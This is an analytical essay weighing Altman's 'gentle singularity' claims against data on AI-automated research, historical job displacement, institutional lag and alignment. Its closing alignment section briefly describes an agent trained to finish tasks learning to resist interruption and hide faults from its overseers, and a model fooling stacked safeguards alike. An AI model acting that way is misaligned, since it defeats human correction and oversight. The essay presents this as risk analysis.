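*The Gentle Singularity* includes a scenario that undercuts its expectation of a smooth transition. Altman imagines a decade of research being done in a month, which would be a 120-fold speed-up. If that lasted three years, as long as Europe took to pass one law, the world would get 360 years' worth of research at the old pace. Altman does not explain how that would feel like the years between 2020 and 2025.

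Altman says the transition might begin with the "larval version of recursive self-improvement" that he sees in today's tools. The blogger prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, thinks this is what Altman meant by "the takeoff has started". OpenAI released Codex less than four weeks before the essay, and a month before that it had added AI self-improvement to the dangers it tracks. It later set a goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The timing suggests that prinz is right but doesn't prove it. If prinz is right, Altman was offering a calm message while announcing the project most likely to disrupt a smooth transition.

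Bottlenecks make a 120-fold speed-up hard to reach. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to do 90 percent of the work, and a 120-fold speed-up requires more than 99 percent. Experiments that take weeks of computing would count toward the slow remainder, even if they were fully automated.

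The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic sketched in 2026: a stall, large gains with people still setting the direction, and full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considered a stall unlikely and placed itself on the second path, where human code review had already become the bottleneck. That path is the closest to Altman's smooth curve, because the people who slow the work down also keep it at a pace everyone else can follow.

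### How far has AI automated AI research?

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which measure their own staff's use of their own products. On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.

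The agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. But one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because so few came.

A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

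OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would inflate the success rate. But they may also have given better agents harder work, which would lower it.

People still supplied most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who work on initial training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher told OpenAI that he had no confidence people would keep this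 advantage for long.

OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people is as good as a full team without agents, each remaining person does the work of about 1.7 people. That gain is large, but far below the tenfold speed-up needed to do a decade of research in a year. The estimate also depends on guesses about a hypothetical trade, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR adds that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

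Anthropic publishes a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude was at least a close collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

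To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Anthropic's product was therefore grading its own contribution. A stepped scale can also make steady improvement look sudden. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 by August.

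Neither company's figures show that AI itself is improving much faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than ever before, but it also had much more computing power, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to agents. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

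A better test is whether each new model improves on the last by more than before. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 percent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. From May to October 2026, agent work per researcher grew 11-fold. The comparison is rough, because the two indexes differ and most of the gain in points came before agents were in heavy use. New research also takes months to reach a finished model. But a strong feedback loop should eventually raise the rate of improvement, which has barely increased so far.

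Outside estimates leave room for a larger effect. At METR's November estimate of a 1.3- to 3-fold speed-up, a decade of research would take about three to eight years. Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal data suggests that the lower end of METR's range is more likely. If the loop is still this weak, progress could stay close to a smooth exponential for a while. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement, and he called for "extreme caution" (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

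The public may not be able to tell when the loop gets stronger. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that automated AI research is unlikely to arrive in one recognisable event, which supports Altman's "bit by bit", but also that it will happen almost entirely out of public view. Outsiders see progress as a series of product releases. If a company's internal models start improving much faster but it releases new ones at the same intervals, each release will bring a bigger jump, even though progress inside the company is smooth.

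### Fast laboratories in a slow world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a better reason to expect gradual change than the shape of the curve. They regard AI as a "normal technology" and argue that turning new methods into products and getting people to adopt them is slower than developing the methods. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. On this view, even a sudden advance in a laboratory would reach hospitals, courts and building sites slowly, because people must first learn what the technology can safely do. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* similarly says that a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

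Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Zvi about whether AI will remain something that people adopt. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to an office's records and train the staff to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. The software company that automated its code reviews within months, once people could not keep up, is a small example of AI removing an obstacle to its own use. But few organisations suit AI as well as a software company does, and a hospital with old records and strict liability rules would be a harder test.

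Slow adoption does not guarantee smooth change either. While people hold back, the gap between what AI can do and what they use it for grows. If one bank or law firm then closes that gap and undercuts its rivals, the rest may have to follow within months. This would look more like the delay and jump that Altman described at DealBook than the smooth curve in his essay.

Slow adoption would also undermine Altman's other promises. If companies and public services take decades to absorb AI, the transition may well be gentle, but intelligence and energy are unlikely to transform most people's lives in the 2030s. AI would have to spread quickly enough to bring abundance within about ten years, yet slowly enough for people to keep adjusting, and he gives no reason to expect that pace.

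## Can workers and institutions adjust in time?

Altman thinks workers and governments will manage even if AI spreads fast, though a slower spread would give them more time to prepare. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything". He accepts that whole classes of jobs will go away, but expects new jobs and growing wealth to make up for the loss.

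Altman used to be less confident about jobs. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* notes that in 2014 he warned of "a new idle class" and considered a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a remedy. In 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero". By 2026 he was saying that the purpose of AI is not to take people's jobs, and calling AI executives "tone-deaf" for predicting that it will. The article describes this as more of an evolution than a reversal, but acknowledges that cynics will attribute it to the industry's falling popularity.

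### The lamplighter and the fake jobs

The lamplighter in *The Intelligence Age* travels to our time and marvels at the prosperity. The comparison is a good argument that technology makes later generations richer, but it doesn't show how the people in between got by. Nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, but nobody today has just lost that job. The lamplighters who lost it when cities put in electric lamps got nothing from prosperity a century later.

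Altman also imagines a subsistence farmer who would think many modern jobs were fake. He hopes that the jobs of the distant future will look "very fake" to us, and has no doubt that they will satisfy the people doing them. This is a fair warning against trusting our imagination. Few people in 1900 could have described a software tester's work, so our failure to picture the jobs of 2040 is weak evidence that there won't be any. Zvi doubts that the farmer would be so dismissive, though. Once someone had explained the modern economy to the farmer, he would probably sort real jobs from fake ones much as a farmer does today.

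The comparison also leaves out pay. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman writes that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". But people can have plenty to do without being paid for it, as retired people do. However satisfying the new activity is, a worker who loses a salary needs someone to pay for it.

### Who recovered from earlier shocks?

Altman calls job change after the industrial revolution "a good recent example" of adaptation. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) gives reason to doubt how good an example it is. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, a period longer than most working lives, output per British worker rose by 46 percent but the average real wage by only 12 percent. Over the first half of the nineteenth century, the profit rate doubled and profits took a growing share of national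 income. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the century.

In Allen's model, the pause in wage growth was part of how the economy grew. New machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits, and owners invested those profits in more machines. Wages caught up once the country had accumulated enough capital.

*Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) used newer data and found a smaller gap between productivity and wage growth. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, reported from an earlier version that GDP per worker grew by 16 percent between 1770 and 1820, and wages by 12 percent. Crafts also distinguishes two ways of adjusting wages for inflation. Dividing wages by the price of what workers buy measures their standard of living, while dividing by the price of what they produce measures their real cost to employers.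 By the second measure, wages grew about as fast as productivity, so labour's share of national income changed little. Other historians put more weight on rapid population growth, which increased the supply of workers and held down their pay.

Crafts's account supports Altman's optimism better than Allen's does. Crafts attributes slow wage growth mostly to slow productivity growth, which was less than 0.4 percent a year until 1830. If he is right, an economy that grew as fast as Altman expects would also raise pay quickly. On Allen's account, growth can bypass most workers for two generations. Neither account makes the period look easy for workers, since even Crafts's figures show them gaining only 12 percent over 50 years. These averages also hide the losses of handloom weavers, whose earnings collapsed as factories took over their trade.

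The history of American telephone operators shows in more detail what happens to individual workers. In the early 1900s, connecting calls by hand was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the national network, which eliminated most of these jobs. Because AT&T reached different cities in different years, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare young women's work in cities that automated early, late or not at all. The data cover 3,000 cities, of which more than 300 automated during the period, according to Conversable Economist (2024).

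Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as those before them, because growth in clerical and service work, including some new kinds of job, made up for the loss. Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women who were already operators from one census to the next using genealogical records, and found that they did worse. A decade later, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work altogether. Many women of that era stopped working when they married, so the effect shows up only in comparison with similar women in other cities. In a summary, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that local economies can adjust fairly quickly, but that automation is "not entirely benign" to the workers it replaces.

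Those cities also benefited from the slow spread of automation, an advantage that office workers may lack now. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, explains why AT&T took nearly a century to automate its switching. The company had built its system around operators, so it had to redesign much of its business first, and the switches paid off only in larger markets. Each city had to absorb losses in one occupation, while clerical work was growing. AI could affect clerical, legal and programming jobs everywhere within a few years.

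Recovery was slower in American regions that competed with Chinese imports, which surged after 2000. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas by how exposed their industries were to those imports. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) reports that the surge levelled off around 2010, but that employment rates and incomes in the worst-hit areas were still depressed in 2019. *Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with colleagues, also tracks individual workers. The number of jobs in these areas more than recovered after 2010, mainly because young adults and immigrants took their first American jobs there, often in low-paid services such as retail and hospitality. Former factory workers rarely moved into the new jobs or to other regions, and on average they never made up their lost earnings.

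| Shock | Who recovered, and when | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| British industrial revolution | Workers after about 1850, some 60 to 70 years in (Allen) | Many who spent their whole working lives in the pause |
| Mechanical telephone switching, 1920–1940 | Later cohorts of young women, with no lasting fall in employment | Women already working as operators, still worse off after ten years |
| Chinese imports, from 2000 | Local job totals, in the decade after 2010 | Most former factory workers, as of 2019 |

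People did adapt in each case, as Altman says, but largely because new people entered the labour market. A labour market can recover within ten years while most of those who lost their jobs never do. In a magazine essay on AI, Autor (2024) nonetheless argues that the industrialised world is "awash in jobs" and will stay that way.

### What if AI can do the new jobs too?

Mechanical switches could connect calls, but they couldn't type letters or serve lunch, so the young women who might have been operators did those jobs instead. Zvi's main objection to Altman is that AI breaks this pattern. If a machine is better than people at nearly everything, he writes, "an AI does the new job too". Economists used to dismiss this idea. In 2017 a group of eminent researchers wrote that history books are usually a safer guide to the future than science fiction, but such scepticism has weakened a good deal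 since, according to a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a new tool lets each worker produce *A* times as much, and competition cuts the price by the same factor. Let *ε* be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Sales then grow by a factor of *A*^*ε*, and the number of workers needed changes by:

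*A*^*ε* / *A* = *A*^(*ε* − 1)

If the tool doubles output per worker, employment falls by about 29 percent when *ε* is 0.5, stays the same when *ε* is 1, and rises by about 41 percent when *ε* is 1.5. So a tool that does half of an occupation's work can still increase the number of people in it. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that an occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because lower costs may raise demand in this way, or because customers want human contact and institutions want a person to hold accountable. The full report, OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework*, therefore rates occupations on how much of the work AI could do, how far the work needs a human, and how elastic demand is.

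The formula assumes that every unit still takes some human work. Once AI does all of that work, demand can grow a thousandfold without creating any jobs. We can learn a lot from history about tools that raise *A*, but very little about what happens when human work is no longer needed.

Altman replies that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. Zvi accepts an exception for things that don't count unless a human does them, so the dispute is over how large that exception is. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks it could matter a great deal. He calls it the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a person being involved. He argues that if machines make everything else plentiful, human involvement will remain scarce and therefore valuable. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*,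 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is interviewing him, asks whether people serving other people could ever be a big part of the economy.

If the economy grew fivefold and people spent just a fifth of their income on human company, care and performance, that sector alone would be as large as the whole economy is now. But if most income went to the owners of machines, everyone else's work would depend on how many musicians and personal trainers those owners wanted to hire.

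People care only so much whether a person or a machine serves them. Callers kept making calls after AT&T replaced its human operators with machines. Much office work also never reaches a customer who might care whether a person did it. A company that outsources its bookkeeping, for example, wants it to be correct and cheap.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages once computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) describes most of what people do as not important enough to bother replacing.

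People would therefore still have jobs in Restrepo's model, but their wages would converge on what the computing needed to do the same work could earn in its best other use. If the computing needed for an hour of bookkeeping could earn $5 elsewhere, an employer has no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than about $5 an hour. A shortage of computing would keep this limit high, but it would fall fast if, as Altman forecasts, a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper every year.

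Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero in the model, but this may not make workers poorer. If total wages doubled while total output grew a hundredfold, labour's share would fall from 60 percent to 1.2 percent. Even if wages fell, workers could buy more if prices fell faster. The exception would be goods such as land, whose price Altman expects to rise.

Arvind Narayanan regards AI as a "normal technology". In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), he argues that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will put everyone out of work at once, even if AI starts to improve itself. But he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, and advises people to build skills that complement AI, such as judgment and taste. He also wants people to set clear boundaries on what AI does, because simply giving up the work would provoke a stronger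 backlash.

Altman himself has moved towards the idea of boundaries. According to the news site Tokenfeed, he wrote in a 2026 blog post with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and called that future unfulfilling and dangerous. This answers Zvi differently from the essays. *The Gentle Singularity* relies on human nature to preserve a role for people, whereas the later post treats preserving that role as a choice. The choice would be hard to enforce, because any company that kept people on for their own good would face rivals that did not.

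### What has happened to jobs so far?

In a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil sorts the forecasts into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar work over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect gradual change over several decades. The "excited" think AI will create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. In his essays, Altman agrees with the "excited" about the outcome and with the "alarmed" about the timing.

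The best-known evidence of harm concerns young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University use monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They group occupations by how much of the work AI can do and compare how employment has changed across age groups since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. An August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap at 19 percent but found no comparable loss across the workforce.

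A gap of 19 percent would appear if employment fell by 11 percent in the exposed occupations while growing by 10 percent elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. The data track how many people hold jobs in an occupation, so they can't show whether a graduate who failed to become a programmer is unemployed or working as a surveyor. ADP's clients may also differ from other employers.

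Timing is another difficulty, because interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just as technology companies were ending a hiring boom. The Stanford team tries to deal with this by comparing workers within the same company, which removes the effect of shocks to the whole company. But this would not account for a company cutting junior programmers in particular because it had hired too many of them in 2021.

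Employers may have stopped hiring juniors because of remote work rather than AI. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and beginners are harder to train when their colleagues are somewhere else. If remote work is the cause, the decline should also appear in remote jobs that AI does badly, and should be absent from AI-exposed jobs that people do on site. The 2025 paper reports that jobs suited to remote work do not account for the whole result. The two causes could still reinforce each other, since a manager who finds a remote beginner hard to teach has more reason to give the work to an AI agent.

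OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told a European Central Bank forum that the feared job losses had not appeared, and gave software development as his example, according to The Standard's *OpenAI economist avers AI does not replace human labour*. This is compatible with the Stanford results, because an industry can employ as many programmers as before while hiring fewer new ones. In its framework report, OpenAI calls AI's effects on the labour market "uneven and difficult to identify".

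Companies' layoff announcements are poor evidence of whether AI is eliminating jobs. In March 2026, Altman said almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI "whether or not it really is about AI" (Fortune, 2026). He has called this "AI washing", though he also said the underlying threat to jobs was real.

If AI is behind the decline among the young, it so far seems to be shutting out beginners while sparing experienced workers. AT&T's switches did the opposite in the 1920s, hurting the women who already had the job and sparing those who came after. The current pattern may be easier to bear, because a 22-year-old can change plans more easily than a 50-year-old. But if nobody trains beginners now, employers will have fewer experienced people to supervise AI in ten years.

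Asirvatham and Mokski, two young OpenAI employees, are more hopeful. In *The future of the firm*, they write that they were both managing their own teams at 24, an age when people normally have junior roles. Their teams include AI agents, so AI in effect let them become managers early. But they work at the company that makes the agents, and a beginner has to be hired before AI can help them advance in the same way.

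Most American companies do not yet report using AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share that do rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months on the same question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half a percentage point a month, half of companies would use AI by about 2031 and 90 percent by the late 2030s. New technologies often spread faster midway through their adoption, so this projection may be too slow. The measure is also crude, because it counts a bank that has automated a department the same as a bakery that drafts emails with ChatGPT.

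Individuals have adopted AI faster. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that, according to a16z, nearly half of American consumers use AI and 25 percent use it daily. He adds that Pew's figure for daily use has more than doubled since March 2026. There has therefore not yet been much chance to test Altman's optimism, or his critics' alarm, against the labour market.

### How long do institutions take?

Altman's timeline leaves governments little time to adjust. He expects abundance in the 2030s, which were just over three years away in December 2026. Past reforms took anywhere from weeks to more than a decade.

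| Reform | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pandemic payments | Law signed, March 2020 | First payments, April 2020 | About two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | Over three years |
| US Social Security pensions | Law signed, August 1935 | First monthly payments, January 1940 | Over four years |
| Universal Credit, a merger of six British benefits | Announcement, 2010 | Officials still moving claimants over, 2025 | At least 15 years |

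If a law proposed in December 2026 took as long as the AI Act, it would come into force in April 2030. A new benefit that followed Universal Credit's timetable would still be incomplete in 2041.

The pandemic payments show that governments can act fast in an emergency. Congress chose a simple fixed sum for most people, and the tax authority already had many of their bank details. Unemployment benefits were harder because each state ran its own system, and some with old software kept people waiting for months. In responding to AI, a government could likewise send more money quickly through channels it already has, but new ones would take longer to build. AI could help write the software and process the claims, but it would not settle the arguments over who should pay.

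Retraining has its own problem, because AI keeps improving while workers study. METR's time horizon for the best agents rose from one hour to at least 16 hours in about 15 months. In the two years a course takes, AI can learn much of what the student set out to learn. Training as a nurse is probably less risky than training as an accountant, but both choices depend on predicting the order in which AI will master different kinds of work, and experts have often got that order wrong.

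The record from the regions hit by Chinese imports isn't encouraging either. The United States had a programme to retrain workers who lost their jobs to trade, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that far more of the extra public money in those regions went to disability, retirement and medical benefits than to that programme.

Governments may be shorter of attention than of time. Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team on the long-term future of society, gave a lecture at Harvard during what some were calling "Black October", when AI systems found serious security flaws in the infrastructure of the internet. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects another emergency to follow that one, and he thinks governments will probably make much of their AI policy amid such emergencies. Officials occupied with cyberattacks would have little attention left for redesigning unemployment insurance.

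### Can the social contract wait for the wealth?

Altman argues that wealth will come first and institutions will adjust afterward. He writes that the world will get so rich so quickly that "we'll be able to seriously entertain new policy ideas we never could ...". He expects a new social contract to form gradually, with the change looking large only "in a few decades".

Growth makes generous policies more affordable. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. If GDP doubled and the payment stayed the same, it would cost a twentieth of GDP. Doubling would take about 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and seven at 10 percent. So the argument works if growth becomes very fast, but the more cautious economists expect AI to add about 1 percent to productivity over a decade.

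Adjustment would be harder if jobs disappeared before the wealth arrived. AI could replace many call-centre staff while saving their employers little, leaving thousands of people out of work and little new money to help them. The government would also lose revenue, since taxes on wages provide most of its income. Britain's industrialisation roughly followed the order that Altman describes. Parliament sent the first inspectors into textile mills in 1833 and introduced unemployment insurance in 1911. These gradual changes did amount to something big, but most of the people who needed them in 1800 had died before the first one was made.

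Zvi reports that the political writer Matt Yglesias asked Altman and others in the industry which policies they have in mind. Zvi imagines them answering honestly that many of the options involve trade-offs people find offensive, such as deciding whose livelihood to protect, and that anyone who names one early will be attacked for it. He imagines them adding that it is safer to wait until the choice is unavoidable, and that by then a superintelligent adviser could help. Zvi thinks this is a strong argument for Altman's silence. He also doubts that anyone could enforce a social contract in such a world, although he expects a very rich society to treat its poorer members well even if nothing forces it to.

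This imagined answer ignores the drawbacks of waiting. A programme has to exist before it can grow, as the pandemic showed, and people are more willing to agree on insurance before they know who will need it. *Three Observations*, published four months before *The Gentle Singularity*, warned that the balance between capital and labour might need "early intervention", which is hard to reconcile with leaving the new ideas until later.

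OpenAI has since given Yglesias a partial answer. Its October 2025 workforce plan, OpenAI's *AI at Work* (2025), still spoke in general terms, saying that new jobs would appear, others would change and some would disappear. In April 2026 it published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which makes actual proposals. According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, these include:

- free or cheap access to basic AI for schools, libraries, small businesses and poorer communities;
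- a shift in taxation from wages towards company profits, capital gains and possibly automated labour;
- safety nets that adapt as conditions change.

Faster, Please!'s *OpenAI: We feel your anxiety* says OpenAI's paper serves a public relations purpose, but credits it with treating the outcome as something society can shape. The paper abandons the idea that policy can wait. In a passage quoted in Precariat Musings' *What happens when the AI spark meets the grievance politics kindling?*, OpenAI writes that institutions and safety nets "could fall behind" unless policy keeps pace with technology.

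Adaptive safety nets are the most direct response to slow legislation. A legislature could agree now that benefits will rise or last longer whenever unemployment passes a set level, and spend nothing extra unless it does. American unemployment insurance already extends payments in states where unemployment is high. But longer payments would do little for the people AI seems to be affecting most at the moment. Claimants normally need a record of recent earnings, which graduates who never got a first job don't have.

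Politicians may act before there is a well-designed plan. Noahpinion cites polls in which Americans have turned sharply against AI, and suggests that both parties may compete for swing voters by promising action against the industry. That would be a fast institutional response, but not the one Altman has in mind. OpenAI launched Ball's team in August 2026, fourteen months after Altman wrote that the takeoff was already under way. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) said the team's task was to work out how to restructure a free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency.

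## How do the essays propose to make superintelligence safe?

People can keep their rights and agency only if AI systems do what people want. Altman writes little about this problem in the three essays. In *The Intelligence Age*, he mentions "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" (quoted by McKay) and says people should start working now to limit the downsides. He does not say what could go wrong with the AI itself.

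In *Three Observations*, Altman writes that there is "a balance between safety and individual empowerment", and expects some safety decisions to be unpopular. He still wants to lean towards empowerment, partly by open-sourcing more, which means publishing models for anyone to download and modify. His reason is fear of authoritarian surveillance, which is sensible if the main danger is who holds the technology. It is a weaker reason if the danger comes from the system itself, because an AI that nobody can control doesn't become controllable when everyone has a copy. A company also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

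Altman first makes alignment a condition of the good outcome in *The Gentle Singularity*. He warns that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a great deal of harm. If a product has 500 million users, a fault that harms one in 10,000 of them harms 50,000 people. He says the remedy "might be something like" solving alignment and then spreading access widely.

### What would count as solving alignment?

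Altman sets a demanding standard for solving alignment, which he defines as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term".

Testing alone cannot guarantee that a system is safe. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A system that passed a million tests could therefore still fail about three times per million requests, or 3,000 times a day if it handled a billion requests a day. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both.

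The word "collectively" raises a problem that better engineering cannot fix, because a group may have no consistent preference. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank three policies on AI:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow | Steady | Fast |
| B | Steady | Fast | Slow |
| C | Fast | Slow | Steady |

If two thirds of voters prefer a slow policy to a steady one, two thirds prefer steady to fast, and two thirds prefer fast to slow, then whichever policy an AI pursued, a majority would prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. An AI that served the collective will would need a rule for settling such cases, and choosing the rule is a political decision. Altman leaves that choice open and asks the world to start a conversation about "how we define collective alignment".

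Altman uses "really" and "long-term" to mean that an AI should sometimes look past what a person asks for. He calls social media feeds misaligned because they exploit people's short-term preferences to keep them scrolling, against their long-term preferences. An AI that corrected for this might close the app at midnight even if the user objected. That is hard to reconcile with the "lot of freedom" he wants users to have. Zvi asks how users can be free if every agent acts on what people collectively want.

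Zvi also points out that the feeds are aligned with the companies that run them. Engineers already know how to build a feed that serves its users better, but companies choose not to, so the example illustrates a bad incentive more than a technical failure. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*, made the related complaint that the feed example gives the wrong impression of the problem. He is most worried that developers will be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal at all.

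Jeffrey Ladish, who studies the risks of advanced AI, partly defended Altman. He reasoned that aligning an AI with a long-term goal is a special case of aligning it with a goal, so anyone who met Altman's definition would also have solved Lifland's problem. Ladish called Altman "wildly optimistic" but thought he had the right target. Ladish is right that Altman's definition covers the hard problem, but Lifland is right that Altman's example describes a much easier one, in which the machine does what its owner wants and the owner wants the wrong thing.

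### What the plan leaves out

Zvi summarizes the plan as "solve alignment" and then muddle through. Altman doesn't say how to solve alignment, how to test whether it has been solved, or who would judge the result. Without a test, a company under commercial pressure could declare success whenever it had a product to sell.

Altman also does not say what to do if alignment fails or comes late. This gap matters because he thinks the takeoff has started, so work on capability will continue even if alignment is unsolved. If superintelligence becomes possible in 2030 but a reliable method of alignment only in 2035, someone has to decide what happens during those five years.

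Altman does not discuss misuse in his plan. An AI that does exactly what its user intends will also help a user who intends an attack, and wide access increases the number of such users. His definition of alignment avoids this in principle, since society does not collectively want attacks. But the AI must then refuse some of its users, and he does not say how it would recognise them.

Altman also does not discuss an AI that resists correction. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. An agent cannot finish if someone switches it off halfway, so this training can also reward behaviour that prevents interruption. A less capable agent would have few ways to act on this tendency, but a superintelligent one might hide a fault from the people who would fix it. Step one of the plan would then look complete when it was not.

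In Altman's defence, an essay of 1,800 words need not contain a research programme, and OpenAI publishes its research elsewhere. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sorted the dangers into human misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society. It also described methods such as using one AI to point out flaws in another's work, and mentioned ways for people to deactivate a system that can copy itself. OpenAI thinks more intelligent models can help align superintelligence but concedes that this is "not yet proven".

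One of OpenAI's principles is to stack several safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before harm occurred. If each of four safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past them all. But a model clever enough to fool one safeguard may fool the other three in the same way, in which case close to one in ten could get through.

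Zvi accepts that none of this was the point of Altman's essay, but he argues that a singularity can stay gentle only if people find the right answers to these questions. The essay's different purpose excuses its lack of a method but not its lack of a fallback, which would have taken one sentence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* gave one in November 2025. It says that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement.

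### Releasing models before alignment is solved

Altman puts alignment before wide access, yet OpenAI gives hundreds of millions of people access to ever stronger models while alignment is unsolved. The plan is about superintelligence, not today's products, so this does not strictly contradict it. But if progress is smooth, as Altman believes, it is not obvious which release to withhold, and a company could sincerely follow the plan and still keep releasing models past the point where it should have stopped.

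OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before, so the current model is the best available evidence about the next. The company says it once thought of AGI as a sudden moment of transformation, for which it could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, and it gives its initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. With iterative deployment, millions of users find faults and abuses that no laboratory would have thought to test for, while the model is still too weak to do much damage. Governments and the public gain experience as well. A company that worked in secret until it believed it had solved alignment would have to try out its theory for the first time on a very powerful system, in a world with no practice at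 handling one.

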